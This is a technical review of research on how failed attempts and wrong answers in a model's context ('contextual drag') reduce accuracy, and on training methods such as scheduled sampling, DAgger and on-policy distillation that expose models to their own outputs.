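Most experiments don't separate the two effects cleanly. A history full of mistakes suggests a careless author, but it may also confuse the model because it is an unfamiliar kind of input. The Codex researchers thought confusion unlikely in their case because the GitHub code the model had learned from contains plenty of similar bugs. That argument is much weaker for the running sum, because few people have written out a hundred running totals with half of them wrong. Some of the drop in accuracy at turn 100 could therefore be exposure bias.

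## How failed attempts in the context affect reasoning models

In the running-sum experiment, Qwen3 thinking models stayed accurate even when every earlier answer in the conversation was wrong. But Qwen3 models with thinking switched on do much worse on a mathematics problem if the context contains a failed solution to it. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, tested 11 reasoning models on eight tasks and found such losses in nearly all of them. They use the term "contextual drag" for a model's tendency to produce new solutions with a similar structure to the failed one. This matters because many systems ask a model to check and improve an earlier attempt, which only works if the model gains more from the attempt than it loses.

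### Solving a problem next to a wrong draft

Each model attempted each problem 16 times with nothing else in the context, then with one wrong draft, then with two. The prompt told the model to check each draft step by step, declare it correct or incorrect, and write its own complete solution if the drafts were wrong. The drafts contained only the written solution, not the hidden reasoning.

The drafts came from the three open-weight models that did best on each task, so the draft in a model's context often contained another model's mistake instead of its own. Cheng and colleagues kept only problems on which those three models had given at least two right and two wrong answers. This removed problems that were too easy or too hard for a second attempt to have much value. It also left some very small sets, such as 10 of the 30 problems from AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition.

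On those 10 problems, one wrong draft lowered the accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, from 51.9% (83 of 160 answers) to 17.5% (28 of 160). GPT-5's accuracy fell from 88.8% to 88.1%, a difference of one answer. The table gives accuracy with no draft, one wrong draft and two wrong drafts on three other tasks: HMMT 2025 (another mathematics competition), GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and the Game of 24 (a number puzzle). To save money, the researchers tested the commercial models only on mathematics.

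| Model | HMMT 2025 | GPQA | Game of 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91% / 85% / 86% | – | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99% / 99% / 98% | – | – |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61% / 49% / 49% | 58% / 36% / 32% | 77% / 57% / 57% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 59% / 21% / 25% | 47% / 17% / 13% | 78% / 42% / 39% |
| Nemotron-32B | 80% / 65% / 65% | 67% / 49% / 37% | 80% / 57% / 52% |
| Qwen3-32B | 50% / 37% / 41% | 58% / 34% / 23% | 78% / 43% / 25% |

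The commercial models appear robust to wrong drafts, but the choice of problems favours them. The problems were moderately hard for the open-weight models, while Gemini 3 Pro solved nearly all of them, so the results show little about how it would handle problems it finds hard. GPT-5's hardest set was HMMT 2024, where it scored 76.6% without a draft, and adding one wrong draft did not lower its score. The GPT-5 results are more reliable than those for Gemini 2.5 Pro, because half of the latter's figures are identical to Gemini 3 Pro's, which could be a copying error.

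Among the open-weight models, greater size helped little. On AIME 2024, Qwen3-32B lost 24 points and Qwen3-8B lost 25. Extra attempts didn't remove the problem either. With five tries per problem, GPT-OSS-20B found the right answer at least once 83% of the time without a wrong draft in its context and 40% of the time with one. Most of the exceptions were weak models on HMMT 2024. A distilled Llama model with 8 billion parameters rose from 5% to 7% with one wrong draft and to 10% with two, perhaps because a stronger model's failed work still contained something useful.

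Prompt length alone can't explain the losses, because correct drafts in the same position generally raised accuracy a great deal. The instruction to check the draft can contribute, however. When Cheng and colleagues left it out, GPT-OSS-20B scored 41.3% on AIME 2024 instead of 17.5%, recovering more than two thirds of its loss. It also did much better on the other three mathematics sets. They note that checking makes responses longer, which can lower accuracy. But leaving out the instruction isn't a general remedy, since it reduced Nemotron-32B's accuracy on GPQA from 49% to 39%.

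### Measuring the resemblance

A wrong draft might only distract a model, or it might lead the model towards the same kind of mistake. The Game of 24 makes it possible to distinguish these effects. The player gets four whole numbers from 1 to 13 and must use each once in an expression that equals 24. An expression can be drawn as a tree, with the numbers as leaves and the operations as internal nodes. The tree edit distance between two expressions is the smallest number of nodes one must insert, delete or relabel to turn one tree into the other.

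Take the numbers 2, 4, 7 and 8, and suppose the wrong draft is

$$(8-4)\times(7-2) = 20.$$

A model might then try $(8-4)\times(7+2) = 36$. This is also wrong, and its distance from the draft is 1, because only one operation has changed. The solution $7\times 4 - 8\div 2 = 24$ has a distance of 5 from the draft. Its tree has the same shape, but all three operations and two of the numbers differ.

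Cheng and colleagues measured how close models' answers were to each wrong draft. Answers written with the draft in view were clearly closer than answers written without it. Some of this could come from models accepting the draft as correct, but the difference remained when the prompt said the draft was wrong. It also remained when the researchers removed a sentence that allowed the model to reuse sound ideas.

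When models retry a programming task, their new programs also resemble failed ones in the context. In *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026), small code models with up to 7 billion parameters retried tasks with or without their failed program in the context. With the failed program there, 33–68% of retries were nearly identical to the previous attempt, compared with 2–14% without it. The tendency to repeat the failed program was about equally strong at every model size, but it hurt the larger models less because their failed programs were better starting points.

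### Knowing that the draft is wrong

If contextual drag came only from failing to notice the error, telling the model about it should solve the problem. Cheng and colleagues therefore repeated the test with a prompt that stated several times that the draft's final answer was incorrect and warned against copying it. Separately, they went back to the original runs and picked out those in which the model had itself declared the draft incorrect. These are the results on AIME 2024:

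| Model | No draft | Wrong draft | Draft labelled wrong | Model detected the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66% | 44% | 25% | 54% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 52% | 18% | 18% | 29% |
| Nemotron-32B | 84% | 68% | 77% | 93% |
| Nemotron-7B | 68% | 53% | 61% | 76% |
| Qwen3-32B | 65% | 41% | 49% | 49% |

The label improved the accuracy of the Nemotron and Qwen3 models but didn't fully restore it. It didn't help GPT-OSS-20B, and it made GPT-OSS-120B worse. One possible reason is that the labelled prompt still required a step-by-step check, which had already lowered GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy.

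On MMLU-Redux, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Nemotron-32B scored 67% without a draft and 80% with a labeled draft. Cheng and colleagues suggest this is because the test depends more on knowledge than on reasoning. A simpler explanation is that the label rules out one of the options, but GPQA is also multiple-choice and no model gained there.

The last column needs more caution. A model probably detects errors more often on problems it understands, so selecting those runs raises the score even if detection doesn't help. This may partly explain the Nemotron results above the no-draft level. The selection makes the GPT-OSS-20B result more striking, because even in the runs where the model correctly rejected the draft, it did far worse than with no draft.

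A rejected attempt evidently still influences what the model writes next. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) describes a similar problem in small agents, which tended to repeat a tool call that had just failed, even when the feedback was perfect. The paper traces this repetition to the tokens of the failed call rather than the error message that followed.

### When refinement makes answers worse

In iterative refinement, a model's latest answer becomes the draft for its next attempt. When Cheng and colleagues tried this with GPT-OSS-20B, its accuracy gradually declined over the rounds, but taking a majority vote among independent answers steadily improved accuracy.

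Whether refinement helps depends on how often it repairs wrong drafts and how often it spoils right ones. Let $p$ be the current accuracy, $r$ the chance of a right answer after a wrong draft, and $c$ the chance of a right answer after a right draft. The accuracy after another round is

$$p' = p\,c + (1-p)\,r,$$

which is lower than $p$ whenever $p(1-c) > (1-p)\,r$. With the AIME 2024 figures for GPT-OSS-20B, $p = 0.519$ and $r = 0.175$, refinement does harm if the model spoils more than 16% of its right drafts. This is only a rough guide, because the value of $r$ comes from other models' drafts, and the chances differ from problem to problem.

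Refinement sometimes leads to a plateau rather than a decline. In *Adaptive Replay Refinement* (Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026), a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model revised its own solutions and gained 0.5 to 2.4 percentage points before progress stalled. In 49% of first revisions, the model reproduced its solution exactly. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, repeatedly revising four solutions gave 81.5% accuracy. A majority vote among fresh samples gave 84.6% but used more computation.

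Bilal and colleagues then designed a method that drops a solution once revision no longer changes it and starts a new one. With equal computation, the method matched majority voting on three of five mathematics benchmarks and scored up to 7.3 points lower on the other two. Seeing its old work did the model little harm, but spending the same computation on new attempts worked at least as well as revising.

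### Two partial fixes

Cheng and colleagues first tried cleaning up the draft before the model used it. In one version, the model revised the draft and then solved the problem with the revised draft in its context. In the other, the model wrote a general strategy without seeing the draft, filtered the draft to keep only the steps that were correct and fitted the strategy, and then solved the problem. Filtering was more reliable than revision. On GPQA, Nemotron-32B scored 67% without a draft, 49% with a wrong one, 48% with a revised one and 68% with a filtered one. Revision may help less because the draft already influences the model as it revises.

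Neither method worked on every task. On a code-reasoning task, Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 76% to 55% when its context contained a wrong draft, and the two methods raised it only to 65% and 63%. Both methods also at least double the compute needed for an answer. A developer could use that compute to discard the draft and sample a second answer instead, so a fair test would compare the methods with fresh attempts that use the same compute.

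The second fix was to train GPT-OSS-20B further on 80,000 examples. In half of them, the draft was wrong, and the model was taught to identify the error and then solve the problem from the beginning without mentioning the draft again. In the other half, the draft was correct, and the model was taught to reuse its answer. After training, accuracy with a wrong draft rose from 17.5% to 40.6% on AIME 2024, but only from 18.8% to 20.7% on AIME 2025. The model also made noticeably worse use of correct drafts. Relying less on drafts reduces the harm from wrong ones, but a model that can't reliably tell which drafts are wrong will also benefit less from correct ones.

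### Wrong answers repeated in a conversation

A bare answer, with no working, can be enough to mislead a model. The experiments in *Pigeonholing* placed a wrong answer either in the user's message, as a suggestion, or in the assistant's earlier turns, as if the model had already given it. The user then asked the same question again without any hint that the answer was wrong. Three commercial models attempted 43 problems about shapes, with these results:

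| Model | No wrong answer | Two earlier wrong replies by the assistant | Wrong suggestion by the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 46% | 17% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 85% | 79% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65% | 38% | 41% |

The paper's headline figures are drops of 38% in mathematics and 40% in programming, relative to each model's original score. In mathematics, the average loss was about 21 percentage points. For programming, the researchers used problems that each model had failed at its first attempt, so those results apply to tasks near the limit of its ability.

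One study tested how repeating a mistake in the context affects three small open-weight models on six multiple-choice benchmarks. Averaged over the benchmarks, Qwen3-4B scored 65% with no mistake in the context, 59% after one mistake and 49% after the same mistake appeared five times. Gemma-2-2B scored 41%, 24% and 16%. In all three models, repeating the mistake five times instead of showing it once lowered the score by at least another 14% of what the model scored with no mistake.

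A series of different wrong suggestions can also lower accuracy. In *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (2026), the user proposed a new wrong option at each turn of a conversation about a medical question. On each of three question sets, at least 14 of 17 models were less accurate than when they saw all the options at once. Larger models were no less susceptible, and Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell by 40 to 60 points.

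As a remedy, *Pigeonholing* adds synthetic errors to the prompts used in reinforcement learning and rewards the model for answering correctly anyway. Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same questions, this raised accuracy by 43% when the assistant's earlier replies were wrong and by 60% when the user's suggestion was wrong. These are again relative gains averaged over models and tasks, and individual results vary widely. When the user suggested a wrong answer, Qwen2.5-3B scored 14% on school science questions after ordinary training and 92% after training with errors. On MMLU-Pro, a harder test it hadn't trained on, the corresponding scores were 16% and 17%, far below the 45% it had reached before reinforcement learning when the context contained no errors.

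In these tests the visible answer was always wrong, so a model could also improve by learning to reject any answer it was shown. Testing the trained models with correct suggestions too would show how much of the gain comes from that shortcut. When the models retried questions after their own answers instead of planted ones, training with errors brought mostly small gains. The researchers note that ignoring a misleading answer and solving a problem after failing it are different skills.

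### Why thinking protected the running sum

Sinha and colleagues suggested that reinforcement learning, or removing old reasoning from the context, protects thinking models from their earlier mistakes, but neither is sufficient by itself. Cheng and colleagues also used Qwen3 thinking models and also removed the hidden reasoning from the context.

Part of the conflict comes from the scoring. Step accuracy in the running sum doesn't penalise a model for continuing from a wrong total, but in the contextual drag tests, carrying over an earlier error usually makes the final answer wrong. The two results are compatible if thinking prevents earlier mistakes from lowering accuracy at the next step but doesn't stop the model from building on wrong content.

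The earlier text also plays a different role in the two studies. A wrong total from forty turns ago has no bearing on the next addition, whereas a failed solution is an answer to the current problem, and the model is instructed to study it. This difference is the most plausible reason for the different results, but neither study isolates it. Isolating it would require showing a thinking model a wrong solution to some other problem before it attempts a hard one.

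The amount of visible text is a weaker explanation. The running-sum task shows the model only numbers, while Cheng and colleagues showed it whole solutions. But bare answers also did substantial harm in *Pigeonholing*. Most of the models there weren't thinking models, but Gemini 2.5 Pro was allowed up to 2,048 tokens of reasoning and still lost 27 points after two wrong replies. Whole solutions may still do more harm than bare answers.

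Difficulty is harder to rule out. One lookup and one addition are easy for a thinking model, while Cheng and colleagues deliberately excluded easy problems. In *Pigeonholing*, five repeated mistakes lowered Qwen3-4B's score only from 97% to 95% on school science questions, but from 41% to 15% on GPQA. Difficulty doesn't fully explain the drops, however. The same model started at about 66% on both MMLU-Pro and a test of human motives, but lost 2 points on MMLU-Pro and 32 on the motives test.

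The researchers also compared individual problems and reported only a weak link between a model's accuracy before and after seeing a mistake. This holds for GPT-4.1, with rank correlations of 0.13 and 0.22, but not for Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 0.73 and 0.70. The problems Gemini solved most reliably before seeing a mistake were mostly still the ones it solved best afterwards. The data show that thinking alone doesn't reliably protect models and that even less than a full failed draft can do harm. They don't separate the effect of seeing an error on the same problem from the effect of a harder task.

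### Newer models and agents

The newest models in the experiments so far are Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which are well behind the leading models of late 2026. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (2026) provides some evidence on later models. It reports how often command-line agents repeated a failed strategy, or a superficial variant of it, after something in their environment had changed. GPT-5.5 did so at least once in 10% of runs and Grok-4.20 in 41%. After one such repeat, the next step was another repeat 9% of the time for GPT-5.5 and 45% of the time for Grok-4.20. The differences between models are large, but without a comparison in which the failed attempt is hidden, we can't tell whether seeing it caused the repeats.

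Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?* GPT-5.4-mini tried to fix 75 real bugs in Python projects, six times each, and failed in 181 attempts. For each failure, the agent started again from the original files, either with no information about the earlier attempt or with some record of it. It succeeded in 54 of the retries with no information and in 71 of those with a shortened transcript of the failure. The difference isn't statistically significant, but the results make it unlikely that the transcript does more than slight harm. With the larger GPT-5.4, the researchers found no significant benefit or harm either.

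The transcript included test results and whatever the agent had learned about the code, as well as the failed attempt. GPT-5.4-mini's success rate was 12 points higher with the transcript than with only a notice that the previous attempt had failed, so the contents were useful. Their benefit may have outweighed some contextual drag, which this design can't measure separately. To measure the drag, researchers would have to keep the test results and file contents in the context and remove only the agent's own failed reasoning and edits.

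## Training models on their own outputs

A model trained only on text it didn't generate gets no practice in continuing its own output. The obvious remedy is to have the model generate some of its training prefixes, but there is no existing text that shows the correct continuations of those prefixes. Methods for training a model on its own output therefore differ in the source of the prefix and the source of the target, which is the token or score the model learns from.

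| Method | Who writes the prefix | What the model learns from |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher forcing | People or a stronger model | The next token of the same text |
| Scheduled sampling | A mixture of the reference text and the model | The next token of the reference text, whatever the prefix |
| DAgger | Mostly an expert at first, later the learner | The expert's choice in the same situation |
| Reinforcement learning | The model | A score for the whole attempt |
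| On-policy distillation | The model | A teacher's probabilities after the same prefix |
| On-policy expert corrections | The model up to a random turn, then an expert | The expert's part of the run |

### Scheduled sampling

Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015), in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*, changed the prefix but left the target alone. Before each prediction, the training program tosses a weighted coin. With probability $\epsilon$ it adds the true previous token to the prefix, and otherwise it adds a token that the model has just predicted. The loss still depends on the reference token at the current position. Because an untrained model's tokens are of little use, $\epsilon$ starts near 1 and falls as training goes on. One of the suggested schedules is

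$$\epsilon_i = \frac{k}{k + e^{i/k}},$$

where $i$ counts the training steps and $k$ sets the speed of the decline.

In an image-captioning test, scheduled sampling raised the BLEU score from 28.8 to 30.6, and a system trained this way won a captioning competition in 2015. When the prefix consisted entirely of the model's own tokens from the start of training, the score fell to 11.2. Bengio and colleagues also tried replacing true words with random words from the vocabulary, which gave a score of 29.2. Some of the gain from scheduled sampling therefore probably came from the regularisation that Schmidt later described, and the rest from practice with the model's own words.

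Huszár (2015), in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model*, objected that scheduled sampling trains the model towards the wrong distribution. His argument uses texts of two tokens. Suppose the training set contains "New York" and "Los Angeles" equally often. When "New" is kept, the model learns that "York" follows it. When "New" is replaced with the model's own "Los", the target is still "York". The replacement is unrelated to the rest of the text, so in these cases the model learns only how common each second word is overall.

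Write $P$ for the data and $Q$ for the model, with subscripts for the first and second token. With unlimited data, scheduled sampling minimises

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_1 \| Q_1) + \epsilon\, \mathbb{E}_{z \sim P_1} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{2|z} \| Q_{2|z}) + (1-\epsilon)\, \mathbb{E}_{z \sim Q_1} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_2 \| Q_{2|z}).$$

The middle term pulls the model's prediction after the word $z$ towards the correct one. The last term pulls it towards $P_2$, the overall frequency of second words. If the model already has the first word right, the best compromise is

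$$Q(w_2 \mid z) = \epsilon\, P(w_2 \mid z) + (1-\epsilon)\, P(w_2).$$

For $\epsilon = 0.5$, the model gives "York" a probability of only 0.75 after "New", and a quarter of its texts are "New Angeles" or "Los York". At $\epsilon = 0$, half are. More data or a larger network wouldn't help, because these probabilities optimise the training objective.

As $\epsilon$ approaches 0, the ideal model under the scheduled sampling objective predicts each word from its position and ignores the words before it. Like the extreme case that He and colleagues mention, this model would pass a test for exposure bias. Huszár suspected that scheduled sampling did well in practice because training stopped before the model reached the optimum.

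### Targets that fit the prefix

In the example of the two cities, the harm comes from a target that doesn't match the prefix. *Optimal Completion Distillation for Sequence Learning* (Sabour, Chan and Norouzi, 2018) avoids this in speech recognition by calculating a new target for every prefix. The model writes the whole transcript itself. For each prefix, an algorithm then finds the next letters that still allow the finished transcript to be as close as possible to the correct one, measured by the number of letters to insert, delete or replace.

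Suppose the correct word is "SUNDAY" and the model has written "SA". Continuing with "UNDAY" gives "SAUNDAY", and continuing with "NDAY" gives "SANDAY". Both are one edit away from the correct word, which is the closest the model can now get, so the training targets for the next letter are U and N. A model trained this way reached a word error rate of 9.3% on recordings of *Wall Street Journal* text, lower than earlier systems of its kind. Calculating the targets requires a single correct answer, so the method works for transcripts but not for essays.

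DAgger, the algorithm that Ross and colleagues designed for imitation learning, gets its targets from an expert instead. In each round, the expert chooses each action with probability $\beta$, and otherwise the learner chooses. DAgger records every situation they reach and the action the expert would take there, even if the learner was in control. It adds these pairs to the data from all earlier rounds, retrains the learner on the whole collection, and lowers $\beta$ for the next round. In the original tests, one learner steered a car in a racing game with a person as the expert, and another played *Super Mario Bros.* with a planning program as the expert.

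In DAgger, the expert answers after seeing what the learner did, so its answers fit the situations the learner reaches. Training on them can keep the learner's error rate low in those situations, as the linear bound on total error requires. Applying DAgger to text was impractical in 2010 because a person would have had to write continuations for millions of half-finished, partly wrong passages. A stronger language model can now supply them.

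### Scoring whole attempts

A model can also be trained on a score for the whole text instead of a target for each token. Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, computed this score with the measures used in testing, such as BLEU. Their method, MIXER, starts with a model trained by teacher forcing, because a model that writes random words would almost never get a useful score. It then keeps teacher forcing for the first part of each text and lets the model write the rest, gradually increasing the model's share until the model writes the whole text.

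For the part that the model writes, the parameters move in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}_{\hat{w} \sim P_\theta}\Big[\sum_t A_t\, \nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(\hat{w}_t \mid x, \hat{w}_{<t})\Big].$$

A positive weight $A_t$ makes the token $\hat{w}_t$ more probable after that prefix, and a negative one makes it less probable. Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards uses the same formula but replaces BLEU with a test of the final answer. In a common version called GRPO, the model attempts each problem several times, and $A_t$ is the attempt's score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight attempts are right, each token in those two gets a weight of about 1.73, and each token in the other six gets about -0.58. If all eight are wrong, the model learns nothing from the problem.

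Since the model generates every prefix, the text no longer comes from different sources in training and use, as long as the tasks and sampling settings are alike. The drawback is that each attempt gets a single score, which doesn't show where a mistake occurred. *On-Policy Distillation*, published in 2025 by the AI company Thinking Machines, gives the example of a model that wrongly answers "21". Training makes the whole attempt less likely, but the score doesn't show whether the model did the operations in the wrong order or made an arithmetic error. If an attempt contains a mistake and a correction and then succeeds, training makes both more likely.

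### On-policy distillation

On-policy distillation replaces the single score with one for each token. The student writes an answer, and a teacher model reads it and computes the probability it would have given to each of the student's tokens. The weight in the formula above becomes

$$A_t = \log P_T(\hat{w}_t \mid x, \hat{w}_{<t}) - \log P_\theta(\hat{w}_t \mid x, \hat{w}_{<t}),$$

where $P_T$ is the teacher. Suppose a student gives "south" a probability of 0.05 after "The Nile flows", and the teacher gives it 0.001. Whenever the student writes "south", that token gets a weight of -3.9. If the student gives "north" 0.90 and the teacher gives it 0.99, "north" gets a weight of 0.1. The penalty falls on the wrong word itself, wherever it comes in the answer.

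After any given prefix, the average of this weight is $-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_\theta \| P_T)$. The model's distribution comes first in this divergence, whereas ordinary training puts the data distribution first. Huszár argued in 2015 that this order suits generation better because it penalises a model for writing things that real writers wouldn't. He considered it impractical because a collection of texts can't provide the probability of a new one, but a teacher model can.

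Developers can combine the two sources of text. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) describes GKD, an early method by Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues in which developers can adjust the share of student-written answers and choose the measure of divergence. The survey also explains a weakness of scoring only the token that the student wrote. A negative weight lowers that token's probability but doesn't identify a better token. The other tokens gain roughly in proportion to the probability they already had, so a good token to which the student gives almost no probability gains very little. Comparing the full lists of probabilities avoids this problem but requires more access to the teacher than companies that sell their best models as a service usually give.

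### Mixing student and teacher turns in agents

Li and colleagues adapted DAgger to agents that fix bugs in real software. The students were Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the teacher was a coding model with 30 billion. At every turn, the teacher proposes an action, and the program randomly carries out either that action or one chosen by the student. Either way, the history so far and the teacher's proposal become a training example. The teacher's share of the turns shrinks over time. In a variant, the student acts alone for the first part of a run and the teacher completes it.

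The training set contained 2,338 tasks. The table shows the share of problems each agent solved on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. The researchers could run 466 of them.

| Training | 4B student | 8B student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| Fine-tuning on the teacher's successful runs | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
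| Student first, then teacher | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| Student and teacher turns mixed | 27.3% | 29.8% |

Training on the mixed runs beat the best existing method, on-policy distillation, by 3.9 and 3.6 points at the two model sizes. Each lead amounts to 17 or 18 tasks, so chance could account for part of it, although mixing also came first at both sizes on 100 held-out tasks similar to the training tasks. Ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's runs achieved about 70% of the total improvement, so that much came from having a teacher. Reinforcement learning did poorly, but the researchers used only 293 tasks for it and the untrained students solved few problems, so the result shows little about the method in general.

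Mixing teacher and student turns helped most early in training. After about 3,000 training examples, the 4B student solved 20 of a fixed set of 100 problems, compared with 13 after on-policy distillation. A weak student working alone soon gets stuck, and the teacher then gives feedback on runs that have little chance of succeeding. When the teacher takes some of the turns, more runs reach the later stages of a task.

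To check whether mixing reduced covariate shift, Li and colleagues let each 4B student work alone on 100 tasks at a temperature of 0.7. They computed the KL divergence of the student's next-token distribution from the teacher's at every token and averaged the results. With ordinary fine-tuning, this average fell from about 0.27 to 0.10 early in training but later rose to 0.126. In the mixed runs, it fell to about 0.10 and stayed there.

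They interpret the later rise as covariate shift, because the teacher's runs don't cover the situations the trained student gets into. The measurement is consistent with this but can't establish it, because it covers only the student's own histories. The student may instead have begun to overfit, in which case it might also have grown worse on new runs by the teacher.

Li and colleagues also conclude that context length is the main remaining obstacle for the mixed-turn agent. They base this on the 2% of runs that ended without a solution, more than half of which had overflowed the context window. In most of the other failures, the agent submitted a patch that didn't fix the bug.

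### Letting an expert take over

In *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) switched once per task from a student model to an expert model. The student begins the task, and the expert takes over at a random turn between 0 and 30 and works to the end. The expert gets no hint that another model wrote the history. In one run, the student spent 29 turns looking for a bug without success, and then the expert found it, fixed it and passed the tests.

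The researchers kept only runs that passed the tests and trained the student only on the expert's turns. The student's turns remained in the prefix, so it learned how to continue from its own mistakes without learning to make them. They then tested a 32-billion-parameter student, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the expert, on SWE-bench Verified:

| Additional training data | Problems solved |
|---|---|
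| None | 31.2% |
| 3,000 runs entirely by the expert | 36.0% |
| 961 corrected runs and 961 by the expert | 39.0% |
| 961 corrected runs and 2,000 by the expert | 40.0% |
| Corrected runs, but training on the student's turns too | 31.8% |
| Corrected runs, including repetitive ones | 36.4% |

Training on the student's turns removed nearly all of the gain, even though all of those runs had succeeded. Fine-tuning the same student only on its own successful runs made it considerably worse. With a 7-billion-parameter student, neither approach made much difference.

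Part of the explanation is that a run can pass the tests and still include steps that aren't worth copying. Some student models read file after file or kept repeating a command, and still solved an easy problem. Lauffer and colleagues removed any run with the same action three times in a row or with at least 20 file-reading commands in a row. Only 3.6% of the runs in the 32B experiment met either condition, but leaving them in lowered the score by 3.6 points. The researchers expect the same problem in reinforcement learning, which also rewards every step of a successful attempt.

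They measured covariate shift differently from Li and colleagues. Two students and the expert each worked on 10 tasks, 50 times per task. An embedding model converted the history before each turn into a list of 4,096 numbers, and the researchers compared the students' histories with the expert's using the Fréchet distance,

$$\|\mu_S - \mu_E\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_S + \Sigma_E - 2(\Sigma_S \Sigma_E)^{1/2}\big),$$

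where $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the average and the covariance of the student's or the expert's numbers. The distance dipped until about turn 10, rose steeply until turn 30 and then kept rising slowly, even though both students had trained on this expert's runs.

This is good evidence that an agent's histories drift away from its training data as a run goes on. It doesn't show how much the drift hurts performance, because a student could handle unfamiliar histories well. Li and colleagues measured how closely a student follows its teacher on the student's own histories, but not how unusual those histories are. A test for exposure bias would have to measure both together.

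### Real mistakes and artificial ones

Planting errors in training prefixes takes less work than collecting a model's own errors, and the *Pigeonholing* experiments found that it can help. In *Retrieving from Your Own Mistakes*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether planted errors are as good as real ones, using a search model instead of a text generator. To answer a question such as where a company's founder was born, the model has to find several passages one after another. Each search uses the question and the passages found so far, so a wrong passage stays in every later query.

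Ordinary training uses only histories made of correct passages. A 0.6-billion-parameter model trained this way found another needed passage in 67% of cases when its history had no mistakes, but in only 28% when it had one or more. Harder questions explain some of that gap, because they produce more mistakes. To separate the two causes, the researchers took 1,358 histories with mistakes and deleted the wrong passages. The success rate rose from 20.8% to 32.1%, so the mistakes in the history had lowered it by 11.3 points, but most of the gap to 67% remained.

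The remedy is a form of DAgger that needs no extra labeling, because the correct target is always a needed passage that has not yet been retrieved. In every version below, half of the training histories were error-free, and the versions differed only in the other half. The score is the share of questions for which the first five results included all the needed passages.

| The other half of the training histories | Complete results |
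|---|---|
| Also error-free | 44.6% |
| Planted wrong passages, fixed set | 47.9% |
| Planted wrong passages, new ones each round | 47.1% |
| Real histories from an earlier model, fixed set | 48.4% |
| Real histories from an earlier model, new sample each round | 47.0% |
| Real histories from the current model, collected each round | 50.5% |

Training on planted errors achieved about half of the full gain, and training on real mistakes from an earlier model did hardly better. Only training on histories from the current model achieved the rest. As a model learns, it stops making some mistakes and starts making others, so old ones become poor practice. The exact size of the advantage from using current histories is uncertain because the table compares single training runs. Over five runs, the best version averaged 49.3%, less than a point above the result for the fixed set of real histories.

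The effect on recovery is clearer. Qiu and colleagues gave the same histories to the ordinary model and to one trained on its current mistakes. With a clean history, the two models had similar success rates, 67% for the ordinary model and 69% for the other. After one wrong passage, the ordinary model succeeded in 25% of cases and the other in 36%. After two or more, the rates were 15% and 29%. The model trained on its mistakes had become much less sensitive to its own errors, as deleting them now helped it by only 2.2 points.

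### When the teacher goes wrong too

In on-policy distillation, the teacher model has to guide the student after prefixes that the teacher would never have written. Its guidance gets worse in these cases because it was trained mostly on other text, and the student's confused reasoning is unfamiliar to it. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Backtracking When It Strays*, call this problem "reversed exposure bias".

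Some of their evidence is weaker than it looks. They report that the teacher consistently gives the student's tokens a lower probability than the student does. This is true on average for any two different models, however good the teacher, because the student sampled those tokens from its own probabilities. They also show that, as the text gets longer, the teacher's predictions after student-written prefixes differ more from its predictions after its own prefixes. The shift is real, but a teacher should predict something different after an error.

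The accuracy of the teacher's own continuations is a better test. *On the Position Bias of On-Policy Distillation* (2026) had a teacher with 4 billion parameters complete mathematical solutions begun by a student with 0.6 billion. The more the student had written, the less often the teacher reached the right answer, and its accuracy soon fell towards the student's. A teacher that can't correctly complete a solution is unlikely to provide good guidance on its next token. The result resembles contextual drag, except that here the student's failed reasoning misleads the teacher.

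The same paper found that training on only the first 30% of each answer worked about as well as training on all of it, while training on only the last 30% taught the student model almost nothing. One possible explanation is that the teacher's feedback is poor late in the answer. Another is that the student usually chooses its approach early, and that choice may matter more than anything after it.

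Wang, Yan and colleagues propose intervening before the teacher's predictions become unreliable. They score each reasoning step the student writes by the geometric mean of the probabilities the teacher assigns to its tokens. If the score falls below a threshold, the program searches back for the step where the score dropped most sharply, and the teacher continues from just before it. The threshold is lower where the teacher's predictions are uncertain, because there may be several good continuations. The training text consists of the student's flawed steps, a word such as "However", and the teacher's correction. This gives the student practice at a kind of correction that published text rarely contains.

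With a 32-billion-parameter teacher, a 4-billion-parameter student trained this way answered 34.2% of AIME 2024 questions correctly per attempt, compared with 21.3% for ordinary fine-tuning and 27.5% for the best earlier method of mixing student and teacher text. Without the search-back step, the student scored 30.8%. In a separate test with smaller models, a version of on-policy distillation that leaves the student's prefixes unchanged scored 32.9%, almost as high as this method's 33.8%. Unreliable feedback from the teacher apparently did little net harm in that test.

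Another option is to train the teacher to continue the student's work. In *How Should Teachers Be Prepared?*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave a teacher unfinished student solutions and used reinforcement learning to reward it for completing them with the right answer. The teacher couldn't delete anything, so it had to work around the student's errors. Its accuracy in continuing student solutions was 2.6 points higher than that of a teacher trained on whole problems.

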